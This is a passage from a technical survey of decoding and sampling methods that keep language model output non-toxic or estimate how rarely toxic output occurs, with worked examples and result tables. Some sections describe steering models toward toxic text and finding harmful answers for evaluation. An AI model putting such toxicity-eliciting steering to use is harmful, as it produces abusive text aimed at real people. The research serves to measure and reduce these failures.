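This calculation suits a word ban better than a toxicity classifier. A classifier gives the whole text one score, and a single rude word may affect that score less in a long passage than in a short one. In Welbl and colleagues' test, longer continuations did not raise the unfiltered toxicity probability. Long texts take many attempts when every sentence has to pass, as when a program scores each sentence separately.

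### Never redrawing a rejected token

Lipkin and colleagues' adaptive weighted rejection sampling works on one token at a time. The program draws a token from the model's probabilities and checks it against the rule. If the rule forbids the token, the program removes it, rescales the probabilities of the rest and draws again, so it never rejects the same token twice.

Suppose that "idiot" has probability 0.90 at some step, "moron" 0.09 and "stranger" 0.01, and the rule forbids the two insults. Plain rejection would need 100 draws on average to reach "stranger". Adaptive rejection needs at most three, and 2.9 on average. In general, the average number of rejected tokens is

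Σ p(x) / (p(x) + Z), summed over the forbidden tokens x

A forbidden token adds noticeably to this sum only if its probability is comparable to Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens. Few tokens are that probable, so the method is usually fast. In Lipkin and colleagues' pattern-matching test, it typically checked only two or three tokens per step.

Adaptive rejection draws from the same distribution as token masking, so it needs the same correction, which depends on Z at each step. Masking computes Z by checking the entire vocabulary, but adaptive rejection checks only a few tokens, so it has to estimate Z.

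The obvious estimate, one divided by the number of draws, is too high on average even for plain rejection. If Z is 0.5, it averages 0.69. Lipkin and colleagues instead let the program continue until it draws a second allowed token, again without redrawing any rejected one. If r is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first allowed token, and n is the number rejected in both rounds, the estimate is

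Ẑ = (1 − r) / (n + 1)

In the example, the program usually rejects both insults in the first round, which gives an estimate of 0.01/3, or about 0.0033. When it draws "stranger" first, the estimate is between 0.33 and 1. The estimates average exactly 0.01, the true Z. Lipkin and colleagues use them as weights in sequential Monte Carlo, which extends several partial texts in parallel and favors those with higher weights.

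One of their tests asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for strings that matched more than 400 complicated patterns.

| Method | Strings that matched | Seconds per pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 57.0% | 0.10 |
| Ten complete samples, with invalid ones discarded | 78.1% | 0.28 |
| Token masking | 97.8% | 6.91 |
| Adaptive rejection, one text | 99.3% | 0.13 |
| Adaptive weighted rejection, five texts | 99.0% | 0.36 |

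Adaptive rejection was about 50 times as fast as masking, and the small difference in their accuracy is within the margin of error. Ten complete samples failed to include a match 22% of the time. This would almost never happen if every pattern had an acceptance probability of 0.57, so a substantial minority of patterns must have had a very low one.

The weights made no difference in that test, but they improved accuracy when the model had to state the goal of a plan in a formal language. Adaptive rejection alone was correct 18% of the time, compared with 53% for the weighted version with five texts. Drawing ten complete samples and discarding the invalid ones was correct 21% of the time.

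### Recording failed openings

Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, keep the exactness of plain rejection but make use of each failure. The program stores the openings that cannot lead to an acceptable text in a tree, where each branch is a next token. It works in four steps:

1. The program draws a complete text, avoiding every opening already recorded as a failure.
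2. If the text satisfies the constraint, the program returns it.
3. If the text fails, the program records its shortest opening that no ending could rescue.
4. In either case, it looks at each position along the text and also records every other next token that the rule forbids there.

For an opening u, let S(u) be the probability that the model continues it without entering a recorded failure. The program then draws the next token v with probability

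new p(v | u) = p(v | u) · S(uv) / S(u)

where uv is the opening with v added. Every S starts at 1, so the first draw is the same as in plain rejection. Each recorded failure lowers some of these values toward the true chance of an acceptable ending.

In the earlier example, a text starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and a banned word follows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. To show the effect of a single record, suppose the program records only the failure it has just seen. If the first draw is A followed by the banned word, recording it removes 0.45 of the total probability. The chance of drawing A next falls from 0.5 to 0.05/0.55, or 0.09, and the chance that the next draw is acceptable rises from 0.5 to 0.91. Once the program has also recorded B followed by the banned word, every draw is acceptable, and A appears 10% of the time, as in the target distribution.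 The odds of A to B among accepted texts are one to nine at every stage, because the program removes only unacceptable texts.

Parys and colleagues tested the method on XML files for fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs to find bugs. They aimed for 100 valid files within 2,000 attempts. Their method needed 440 attempts, and a simpler version that recorded only forbidden first tokens needed 893. Plain rejection fell short of the goal, as did ordinary adaptive rejection, which records only the failures it has drawn. Sampling from the exact distribution also let the fuzzing cover more code. In one hour, the files reached about 7,985 lines of the tested code, compared with 7,115 for files produced by token masking.

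The method can still fail when acceptable text is too rare. When the task was to generate database test files, no exact method produced 100 valid files within 2,000 attempts with the Qwen models.

### Editing an acceptable text

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues avoid waiting for an acceptable text by starting with a masked sample and repeatedly rewriting its ending, as described earlier. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample by making a long series of random changes. The program accepts a change from text y to text y′ with probability

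min(1, p(y′) · q(y | y′) / (p(y) · q(y′ | y)))

where q(y′ | y) is the chance that the rewriting procedure turns y into y′. The formula should contain the target probabilities, p(y′)/Z and p(y)/Z, but the two factors of 1/Z cancel. The program therefore never has to estimate Z, and the user sets the cost by choosing the number of rewrites.

Early texts still have masking's distortion, and Parys and colleagues object that no principled rule tells a user when to stop rewriting.

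In one test, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write test files for the database program SQLite. Only 2 of 500 ordinary samples satisfied the grammar, so plain rejection would need about 25,000 samples to produce 100 valid files. Their method, with ten rewrites per file, needs 1,100 generations for the same 100 files, and many of those are partial. In an hour of fuzzing, the best version of the method reached 33.7% of the branches in SQLite's code, compared with 28.3% for plain masking.

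| Method | Distribution of the outputs | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rejection | exactly the target | Z, with 1/Z complete texts on average |
| Adaptive rejection, one text | exactly that of token masking | the number of forbidden tokens about as probable as all the allowed ones together |
| Adaptive weighted rejection, several texts | approaches the target as the number of texts grows | the same, multiplied by the number of texts |
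| Constrained adaptive rejection | exactly the target | the probability of failures not yet recorded |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | approaches the target as the number of rewrites grows | the number of rewrites |

### Why a toxicity classifier leaves little to prune

Most tests of these methods involved code, molecules and data formats. In such tasks, a program can often detect early that a text has failed. If a file must start with a bracket, a text that starts with any other character fails no matter how it continues. Parys and colleagues report that their method helps most when the rule allows only a few tokens at each position. In their molecule and program-synthesis tests, the grammar typically allowed 1 to 20 tokens out of more than 128,000.

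A classifier that judges whole sentences can rarely reject one from its opening alone. "You are a complete" can end with "stranger", and even an opening that contains an insult might get a low toxicity score if the rest of the sentence condemns the insult. A program also cannot easily work out which endings would pass. Ahmed and colleagues explain that no known method efficiently updates a neural classifier's result for a longer text by processing only the new token. Converting even one artificial neuron into a logical circuit is NP-hard, so no fast general method for the conversion is known.

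The adaptive token method therefore cannot reject anything until the last token, when it may be too late to avoid a toxic sentence. Constrained adaptive rejection has a similar problem, because each failure rules out only one text or a small group of texts with the same opening. At a perplexity of 20, a typical 20-token continuation has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. Recording a million such failures individually would remove only about 10⁻²⁰ of the total probability, leaving the method almost as slow as plain rejection. Parys and colleagues call this the method's main weakness and give the example of a rule that requires a particular token at position 20, which a program can check only after 19 unconstrained tokens.

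Markov chain Monte Carlo is easier to adapt, but it loses its main advantage. Masking cannot guarantee that the starting text or a new ending is non-toxic, so the program would have to find the first acceptable text by ordinary rejection, which takes 1/Z draws on average. It could then propose unconstrained endings and reject the toxic ones. If it kept a harmless opening, most new endings would probably be acceptable, but moving to a very different opening might take many attempts.

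A program could also reject an opening once its score passed a threshold such as 0.99. This would save computation but change the constraint, because the program would also discard sentences that would have become acceptable by the end.

### What a clean test establishes

Rare events are as hard to measure by sampling as they are to produce. If the true toxic rate is p, the chance that n independent samples contain no toxic text is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

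p = −ln(0.05) / n, or about 3/n

If none of n samples is toxic, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the toxic rate is below about 3/n. The rate could still be 0.3% after 1,000 non-toxic samples, and a single prompt's rate could still be 11% after 25 non-toxic continuations. To support a claim of less than one toxic text per million, we need 3 million samples, none of them toxic, which takes about a week of computing at 0.2 seconds per sample.

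Estimating a rate takes even more samples than bounding it. A margin of error of about 20% (a standard error of 10%) requires roughly 100/p samples, or 100 million for a rate of one in a million. Classifier errors also limit what can be measured, because a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless text in 10,000 cannot directly measure a rate of one in a million.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much a small test can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five instruction-tuned models. When they took only each model's most predictable answer, Llama 3.2 1B responded harmfully to 16.6% of the requests and Olmo 3 7B to 0.3%. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 99.5% of the requests and Olmo to 17.9%. The model that judged the answers may have wrongly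 flagged some of them. If it flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if none did. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the error rate was lower than that, at least for Olmo's answers.

### Importance sampling

Low-probability estimation is the study of how to measure rates that are too small for ordinary sampling. Its main tool is importance sampling. The program draws texts from a second distribution, q, in which the rare event is common, and uses weights to correct for the change:

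estimated rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ [p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)] · 1[yᵢ is toxic]

Suppose the model has only one toxic output, with probability 0.0001, and q produces it half the time. Each toxic draw gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 of 100 draws from q will be toxic, so the estimate is close to 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001. The standard error is 10% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about a million draws for the same precision.

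The method becomes unreliable if q rarely produces some of the toxic outputs. Suppose there is a second toxic output, also with probability 0.0001, but q produces it only once in a million draws. The true rate is now 0.0002, but a test of 100 draws will almost always miss the second output and estimate about half that. About once in 10,000 tests, the second output will appear with a weight of 100, and the estimate will be about 1. These rare overestimates make the average over all tests correct, even though almost every test underestimates the rate.

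The ideal q is the model's own distribution restricted to toxic texts. Every draw would then have the same weight, so one draw would be enough. But sampling from that distribution is the same problem as before, now with toxic text as the wanted property. Rejection sampling would need, on average, 1/(toxic rate) draws from the model to get one toxic text.

### Tests on single tokens

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular token. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight ways of generating random prompts. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the randomness came from the prompt. To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts, and they selected tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation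 method could use only 65,536 model runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have missed the token.

Two methods used importance sampling. One treated each prompt position separately and raised the probability of tokens that, on average, increased the target token's score. The other changed prompts one token at a time, so it could also find useful combinations of tokens. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

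Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the rate without finding any prompt that caused the event. Their best method of this kind splits the model's final activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them. This turns n real activations into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion. The method was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton argue that such methods are still worth developing because importance sampling depends on finding examples, which can be impossible in practice even when the rate is easy to estimate. For instance, finding an input that gives a chosen output of a secure hash function is infeasible, but estimating how often random inputs would produce that output is easy.

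### Reaching a rare event in stages

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to the same test, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If half of the samples that reach each of 20 stages pass it, the probability of passing all 20 is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A few hundred samples per stage are enough to estimate each pass rate accurately.

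The program starts with a population of activations that resemble those from ordinary prompts. It scores each one by how far the target token leads or trails its strongest rival. It discards the lowest-scoring activations, those below a threshold, and replaces them with copies of the others. It then makes small random changes to the copies so that they differ from one another, rejecting any change that would take a copy's score below the threshold. It repeats this with higher thresholds until the target token is ahead, then multiplies together the fractions of activations that survived each stage.

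Parulekar and Liu also replaced the rule for scoring estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate r, Wu and Hilton used the loss

p/r − ln(p/r) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling gives zero whenever it finds no example. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which are unavailable in real use. Parulekar and Liu's rule needs no such adjustment:

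loss = ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = r

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when r is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low has about the same loss as one ten times too high. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the rule ranks estimates of a given probability in the same order as Wu and Hilton's.

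The top-ranked method depended on α. With α = 1.5, multilevel splitting was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate as the recombination method on the two-layer model. With α = 2, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate, which the rule penalizes less. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The reference values for these tokens are also uncertain, because an event with a rate of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

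These tests are far from measuring toxicity. They cover a single token chosen without randomness, after prompts made of independently drawn tokens, in models with at most four layers. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. Parulekar and Liu's method also samples activations that may not correspond to any real text, and they warn that its estimates are not safety guarantees.

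### Rare events in whole outputs

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to complete answers. They sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 10⁻⁴.

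*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates much smaller rates, including on GPT-2 Small. The method trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while limiting how far the copy moves from the original so that the weights remain stable. The training needs no examples of the event, which would be hard to collect. For events that depend on the presence of particular tokens and have rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the training.

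After training, each estimate on GPT-2 Small took only 128 samples. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of one in ten million from one in ten thousand, but not to show that a detoxification method has halved the rate of a rare failure.

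## Can a decoder estimate where a sentence is heading without sampling many endings?

If a decoder could compute the probability that each possible next token would lead to acceptable text, it would not need rejection sampling's repeated attempts. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a real language model and toxicity classifier, so several methods estimate them.

### The ideal rule for the next token

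The rule for the first token, p(v) · Z(v) / Z, also applies at every later step. After an opening u, it becomes

p(v | u, constraint) = p(v | u) · Z(uv) / Z(u)

where Z(u) is the chance that the base model finishes u acceptably, and uv is u with v added. A program that follows this rule at every step samples exactly from the target distribution. The probability of a whole text is the product of its steps, and the Z(uv) in each numerator cancels the denominator of the next step. What remains is p(y) · Z(y) / Z. For a finished text y, Z(y) is 1 if the text is acceptable and 0 if it is not.

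Ahmed and colleagues also apply the rule to a classifier that returns a score between 0 and 1, in which case Z(u) is the average score of the finished texts. Suppose the prompt is "You are", and the model can continue it in only four ways.

| Continuation | Base model | Non-toxic score | Product | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a joke | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.2 | 0.084 | 0.13 |
| a star | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 1 | 0.180 | 0.29 |
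| so kind | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 1 | 0.360 | 0.57 |
| so dumb | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

The products add up to Z = 0.628. To choose the first token, the program must compute the average score after each option. This average is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44 after "a" and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 after "so". The probability of "a" falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.44 / 0.628 = 0.42, and that of "so" rises from 0.4 to 0.58. "You are a joke" keeps a probability of 0.13 because its score is low but not zero. A yes-or-no constraint with a threshold of 0.5 would remove it.

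The sum is easy to compute with four texts but infeasible with a real vocabulary. Ahmed and colleagues point out that even the probability that a language model's text ends with the word "love" is intractable to compute, although checking the last word of a given text is trivial. Any exact method would have to add up the probabilities of every text that ends that way.

A decoder could sample some endings for each candidate token and average their toxicity scores. With ten endings for each of ten candidates, a 20-token continuation would require 19,000 extra tokens. Even then, a candidate with a 5% chance of a toxic ending would show none in its ten samples about 60% of the time.

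### Following several partial texts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo writes several continuations in parallel and shifts its effort toward the promising ones as it goes. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. The program starts with K copies of the prompt and extends each by one token drawn from the base model.
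2. It gives each partial text the weight ψ(uv) / ψ(u), where ψ is some estimate of Z. A token that improves the text's prospects gives a weight above 1.
3. It resamples, which means drawing K texts from the current K with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Texts with high weights are likely to be copied, and those with low weights tend to disappear.
4. It repeats these steps until the last token, where the classifier's real score replaces the estimate. It then returns one finished text, chosen with probability proportional to its final weight.

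If the program draws tokens from some other distribution q, it multiplies each weight by p/q, as in importance sampling.

With 1,000 copies of "You are", about 600 continue with "a" and 400 with "so". If ψ is exact, resampling changes these numbers to about 420 and 580, which matches the target. With four copies, there is a 13% chance that all of them continue with "a", in which case resampling cannot produce "so".

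Multiplying together the average weight from each step gives an estimate of Z that is correct on average, however poor ψ is. A poor ψ makes the estimate vary more, so the program needs more texts. If ψ is the same for every text, the weights don't distinguish between texts until the end. The method then amounts to drawing K complete texts and choosing one with probability proportional to its score, much like best-of-N.

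Lipkin and colleagues get useful weights from their token rules. A toxicity classifier helps less partway through a sentence, because "You are a" and "You are so" are both harmless so far.

### Learning to predict the final score

In twisted sequential Monte Carlo, Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to supply ψ, which they call a twist function. The best possible twist function is the expected final score, which is proportional to Z(u).

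Zhao and colleagues train the twist, ψ, with contrastive twist learning, which compares two sets of partial texts. One set comes from complete texts that follow the target distribution, cut off at various lengths. The other comes from the distribution that the current twist produces. Training raises ψ on the first set and lowers it on the second until the two distributions match. Because texts that follow the target distribution are hard to find, they build the first set by generating complete texts with the current twist and weighting them by their real scores.

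The program can also use the twist to draw tokens, with probabilities proportional to p(v | u) · ψ(uv). This is the ideal rule with an estimate in place of Z. FUDGE chooses tokens the same way, and Zhao and colleagues treat its training as another way to learn a twist. Unlike FUDGE, twisted sequential Monte Carlo also keeps weights that can correct the twist's errors.

The toxicity experiment tried to find toxic text rather than avoid it. The base model was TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, and the prompt was "Once upon a time, there was a". A story qualified only if a classifier gave it more than a 99% chance of being toxic. Rejection sampling can require hundreds of thousands of stories to find one that qualifies.

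When Zhao and colleagues drew tokens from the base model and weighted only the finished stories, they generally found no qualifying story. Resampling with the learned twist eventually gave nearly exact samples from the target distribution, but it required many stories. When they also used the twist to choose tokens, they needed orders of magnitude fewer stories because the twist gave a good estimate of where each one was heading. Resampling then made no further difference.

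A second test used a softer target, which multiplied each story's probability by its chance of being toxic. Zhao and colleagues measured KL divergence in both directions between this target and the text generated with each twist. The figures were 1.11 and 1.07 for the twist trained by contrastive learning, 3.24 and 2.00 for the one trained with FUDGE's method, and 0.98 and 1.32 for a model fine-tuned with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The contrastive twist therefore came about as close to the target as fine-tuning did, without changing the model's weights.

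Zhao and colleagues note that changing one sign would turn a sampler of harmless text into a sampler of harmful text. The reverse should also work, but they did not test it. Their results come from one prompt and a very small model, so they provide little evidence about ordinary detoxification. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* presents RePULSe, which uses a learned sampler of this kind to find bad outputs and then retrains the model to make them less likely.

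### When one text carries all the weight

After several steps without resampling, one text often has nearly all the weight. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / Σᵢ Wᵢ²

where the weights Wᵢ add up to one. Four equal weights give an effective sample size of 4. Weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.06, so the program is doing the work of four texts for little more than the benefit of one.

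Resampling makes the weights equal again by copying heavily weighted texts and deleting lightly weighted ones, which reduces variety. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) therefore recommends resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) restores variety after resampling with Metropolis–Hastings steps, a form of the Markov chain Monte Carlo editing described earlier.

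A high effective sample size can hide a loss of variety. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, point out that 32 equally weighted texts have the highest possible effective sample size even if they descend from only a few openings. Under one standard resampling scheme, a text with 1% of the weight among 32 texts disappears 68% of the time. Their method limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights to about 5.8 instead of making them equal, so it leaves most texts with moderate weights alone. In 13 of 15 comparisons on reasoning problems, this made it more likely that at least one of the final texts had the right answer.

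Shared openings can also bias toxicity tests. If a researcher takes all 25 continuations of a prompt from one run, many may be very similar, and expected maximum toxicity will be underestimated. Getting independent continuations requires 25 separate runs, which at 32 texts per run is 800 texts for each prompt.

### Looking ahead with a simpler model

Dang and colleagues' method for token rules predicts endings with a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the base model. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) extends this approach to toxicity. Its hidden Markov model is in one of 4,096 states at each position. The state determines the probability of each token and of each possible next state. Once the state is known, earlier words have no further effect on the prediction.

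The classifier must be simple too. TRACE gives every token x in the vocabulary a weight w(x) between 0 and 1, and multiplies the weights of all the tokens in a text to estimate its chance of being non-toxic. With both simplifications, the program can work backwards from the end of the text. If E(t, z) is the expected product of the weights still to come when the model is in state z at position t, then

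E(t, z) = Σ p(z′ | z) · w̄(z′) · E(t + 1, z′), summed over every next state z′

where w̄(z′) is the average token weight in state z′. After the last token, E is 1.

Suppose there are only two states, calm and hostile, with average token weights of 0.99 and 0.7. A calm state stays calm 90% of the time, and a hostile one stays hostile 80% of the time. With one token left, the expected product is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.96 from the calm state and 0.76 from the hostile one. With two tokens left, the same calculation gives 0.91 and 0.61. Each step back takes at most four multiplications per pair of states, no matter how many texts the vocabulary allows.

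The program calculates this table once and reuses it for every prompt. During generation, it works out which states are likely after each candidate token, averages their table values, and multiplies that average by the token's own weight and its probability in the base model. An opening that often leads to insults becomes less likely, even if its tokens have weights near 1.

On one graphics card, Weng and colleagues took 18 hours to generate 10 million training texts for GPT-2 Large and 2 hours to train the hidden Markov model. Fitting the token weights for a new property then takes about ten seconds, and generation takes about 10% longer than usual. The results in the table use 25 continuations per prompt, with 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 Large and 1,000 for Gemma 2B. The sharpened version exaggerates the differences between the estimates before applying the estimates.

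| Model | EMT | TP | Perplexity | Distinct 3-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unmodified | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 Large, TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.5 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 Large, TRACE sharpened | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2B, unmodified | 0.359 | 23% | 15.8 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2B, TRACE | 0.189 | 2% | 17.7 | 0.85 |

Weng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The fine-tuned model had the same toxicity probability as TRACE, 2.6%, but its text became less varied, with a distinct 3-gram score of 0.78.

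The comparison with older decoding methods is less informative because Weng and colleagues list DExperts at its 2021 figure of 12.8%, not the 2.1% that Deng and Raffel got by rescoring the same output. The two sets of scores are probably comparable, since Deng and Raffel's figure for the unmodified model, 25.7%, is almost the same as the 25.4% here. If so, TRACE removes about as much toxicity as DExperts, with lower perplexity and much less computation per token.

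The token weights only roughly approximate a classifier. Weng and colleagues fitted them to Perspective scores and compared their predictions with a neural network's. The prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.386 for the token weights and 0.007 for the network. Like a word list, the weights miss insults made of individually harmless words. Perspective also scored the final text, which favors a method fitted to its scores.

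The hidden Markov model is the other weak point. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, found that such models barely react to context. Replacing "coach" with "employee" in the opening "they fired the coach after just one" hardly changed the prediction for the next word, though "season" and "game" should become less likely.

Their solution is to have the language model read the context and the hidden Markov model predict the endings. A small extra layer converts the language model's internal representation into probabilities for the hidden Markov model's starting state, and the rest works as in TRACE. This reduced the hidden Markov model's perplexity by 10% to 15%. Yidou-Weng and colleagues report that toxicity fell from 0.254 to 0.015, or 1.5%, while generation took 14% longer. They call this average toxicity, but the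 starting figure equals TRACE's toxicity probability for unmodified GPT-2 Large. If it is the same measure, the result is barely better than sharpened TRACE's 1.6%, so better predictions did little to reduce toxicity further.

### Estimating many endings from one draft

SConE, the method that Ahmed and colleagues propose, keeps the neural classifier and approximates it near a draft of the ending. To choose each token, the program does the following:

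1. It takes the base model's ten most probable next tokens as candidates.
2. For each candidate, it drafts the rest of the text with the help of ModernBERT, a masked language model. Such a model fills gaps using the words on both sides. The program starts from a rough ending and repeatedly redraws parts of it, several at a time.
3. It uses ModernBERT's probabilities at each position, given the rest of the draft, to build a factorized distribution like the one in locally constrained resampling.
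4. It calculates the expected embedding, the average of the token embeddings over every text in that distribution. Since the positions are independent, this takes one weighted average per position.
5. It runs the classifier on the draft and calculates the gradient, which shows how the score would change if the embedding changed slightly.
6. It uses the gradient to estimate the average score of all the texts around the draft, and adjusts the candidate's probability accordingly.

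If s is the draft, φ(s) its non-toxic score, e(s) its average embedding and ē the expected embedding, the estimate is

estimated score = φ(s) + ∇φ(s) · (ē − e(s))

Suppose the candidate is "complete" and the draft ends with "stranger". To keep the arithmetic simple, let each embedding be a single number, 0.1 for "stranger" and 0.9 for "idiot". The draft's score is 0.95, and the gradient is −0.5. If ModernBERT gives "stranger" a probability of 0.4 and "idiot" 0.6, the expected embedding is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58. The estimated score is 0.95 − 0.5 × (0.58 − 0.1) = 0.71. This is lower than the draft's own score because the gradient captures some of the risk that the sentence ends with "idiot", using only one draft.

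The straight-line estimate misses some of the toxicity. If "complete idiot" has a non-toxic score of 0.1, the true average is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.44. The approximation gives "complete idiot" a score of 0.55, because it assumes that the classifier's score keeps changing at the same rate as it does near the draft. The problem is worse when the classifier is confident. For a typical classifier, the slope is proportional to φ(1 − φ), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.01 at a score of 0.99. The slope at a clearly harmless draft therefore reveals little about toxic alternatives nearby. Using several drafts helps, because some will contain the insult.

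The paper's pseudocode also departs from the ideal rule in the last step. It passes the estimates through a softmax, which replaces each estimate q with e^q before rescaling. The ideal rule would exclude a token with an estimate of 0, but the softmax only lowers its weight by a factor of 2.7 relative to a token with an estimate of 1. Such mild steering is unlikely to produce the results below, so the code that produced them may scale the estimates differently.

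### The test on Llama 3.2 1B

Ahmed and colleagues tested SConE on 200 toxic and 200 non-toxic prompts chosen at random from RealToxicityPrompts. They generated ten continuations of up to 25 tokens for each prompt. They used one RoBERTa-based classifier both to steer the text and to score it, and measured perplexity with Llama 3 70B.

SConE was compared with random sampling, beam search and best-of-N. Beam search used five beams and a temperature of 0.3. Best-of-N used N = 10, with a top-p of 0.9 and a min-p of 0.1, which excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one.

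| Method | TP, all prompts | TP, non-toxic | TP, toxic | EMT, all prompts | EMT, non-toxic | EMT, toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 37.25% | 10.0% | 64.5% | 0.371 | 0.132 | 0.611 | 12.18 |
| Beam search | 17.25% | 3.0% | 31.5% | 0.182 | 0.043 | 0.321 | 8.00 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.75% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.079 | 15.46 |
| SConE | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 14.88 |

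Ahmed and colleagues attribute beam search's lower toxicity and perplexity to repetitive output.

Best-of-10 failed on 11 of the 400 prompts and SConE on one. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but it comes almost entirely from the toxic prompts, where best-of-10 failed nine times and SConE never failed. On non-toxic prompts, best-of-10 failed twice and SConE once. With a single failure in 400 prompts, SConE's true failure rate could still be as high as 1.4%.

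The nine failures on toxic prompts also show that best-of-10 struggles when most of a prompt's samples are toxic. The same classifier chose and scored the text, so an output could count as toxic only if all ten samples did. If about 76% of a prompt's samples are toxic, best-of-10 has a 50% chance of returning at least one toxic output in ten. With N = 25, that chance would fall to about 1%.

SConE probably uses more computation than best-of-25. For each prefix, it runs two drafting chains, each starting with 25 tokens from the base model. If it does this at every step, a 25-token continuation requires at least 1,250 drafted tokens, or ten times as many if every candidate has its own chains. Best-of-10 generates 250 tokens and best-of-25 generates 625. SConE also has to run ModernBERT and calculate gradients. Ahmed and colleagues compare the methods by toxicity and perplexity, not by running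 time, so the experiment does not show which method removes more toxicity for the same computation.

They also steered text toward positive movie reviews and toward particular topics. SConE performed better in both tests, but the review results for best-of-N are inconsistent. The table reports an average score of 60.7%, while the text reports 70.8% for the average of each prompt's lowest score, which cannot exceed the overall average. In the topic test, SConE kept at least 90% of the continuations on topic for 98.4% of the examples, compared with 95.4% for best-of-N. SConE's perplexity was also slightly lower.

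### Reversing the task

Ahmed and colleagues also steered the model toward toxic text, so in this case higher toxicity means better control. This constraint is harder to meet because toxic text is rare after a non-toxic prompt.

| Method | TP, non-toxic prompts | TP, toxic prompts | EMT, non-toxic prompts | EMT, toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 37.0% | 88.0% | 0.396 | 0.831 | 13.97 |
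| SConE | 88.0% | 99.5% | 0.858 | 0.966 | 23.87 |

Best-of-10 now returned the most toxic of ten samples. To produce ten outputs per prompt, it drew 100 samples, and for 63% of the non-toxic prompts none of them was toxic. SConE found toxic text for 88% of those prompts. This is the paper's strongest evidence that looking ahead helps when acceptable text is rare.

The sampling settings may account for part of the gap. SConE could choose any of the ten most probable tokens, while the min-p setting prevented best-of-10 from choosing many of them. SConE's perplexity also rose to 23.87. Some rise is inevitable, since toxic continuations of harmless prompts are improbable under the base model. But perplexity would also rise if the steering produced odd phrases that the classifier mistakes for toxic ones.

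The results cannot separate these explanations, because the same classifier both steered and scored the text. Best-of-10 had the same advantage, but it could exploit the classifier's mistakes only when they appeared among ten ordinary samples. SConE uses the classifier to score ten candidates at every step and also uses its gradient, so it has many more chances to exploit those mistakes. Scoring SConE's 4,000 continuations with a second classifier would show whether its lead over best-of-10 shrinks, as TIDE's lead over reward-augmented decoding did.

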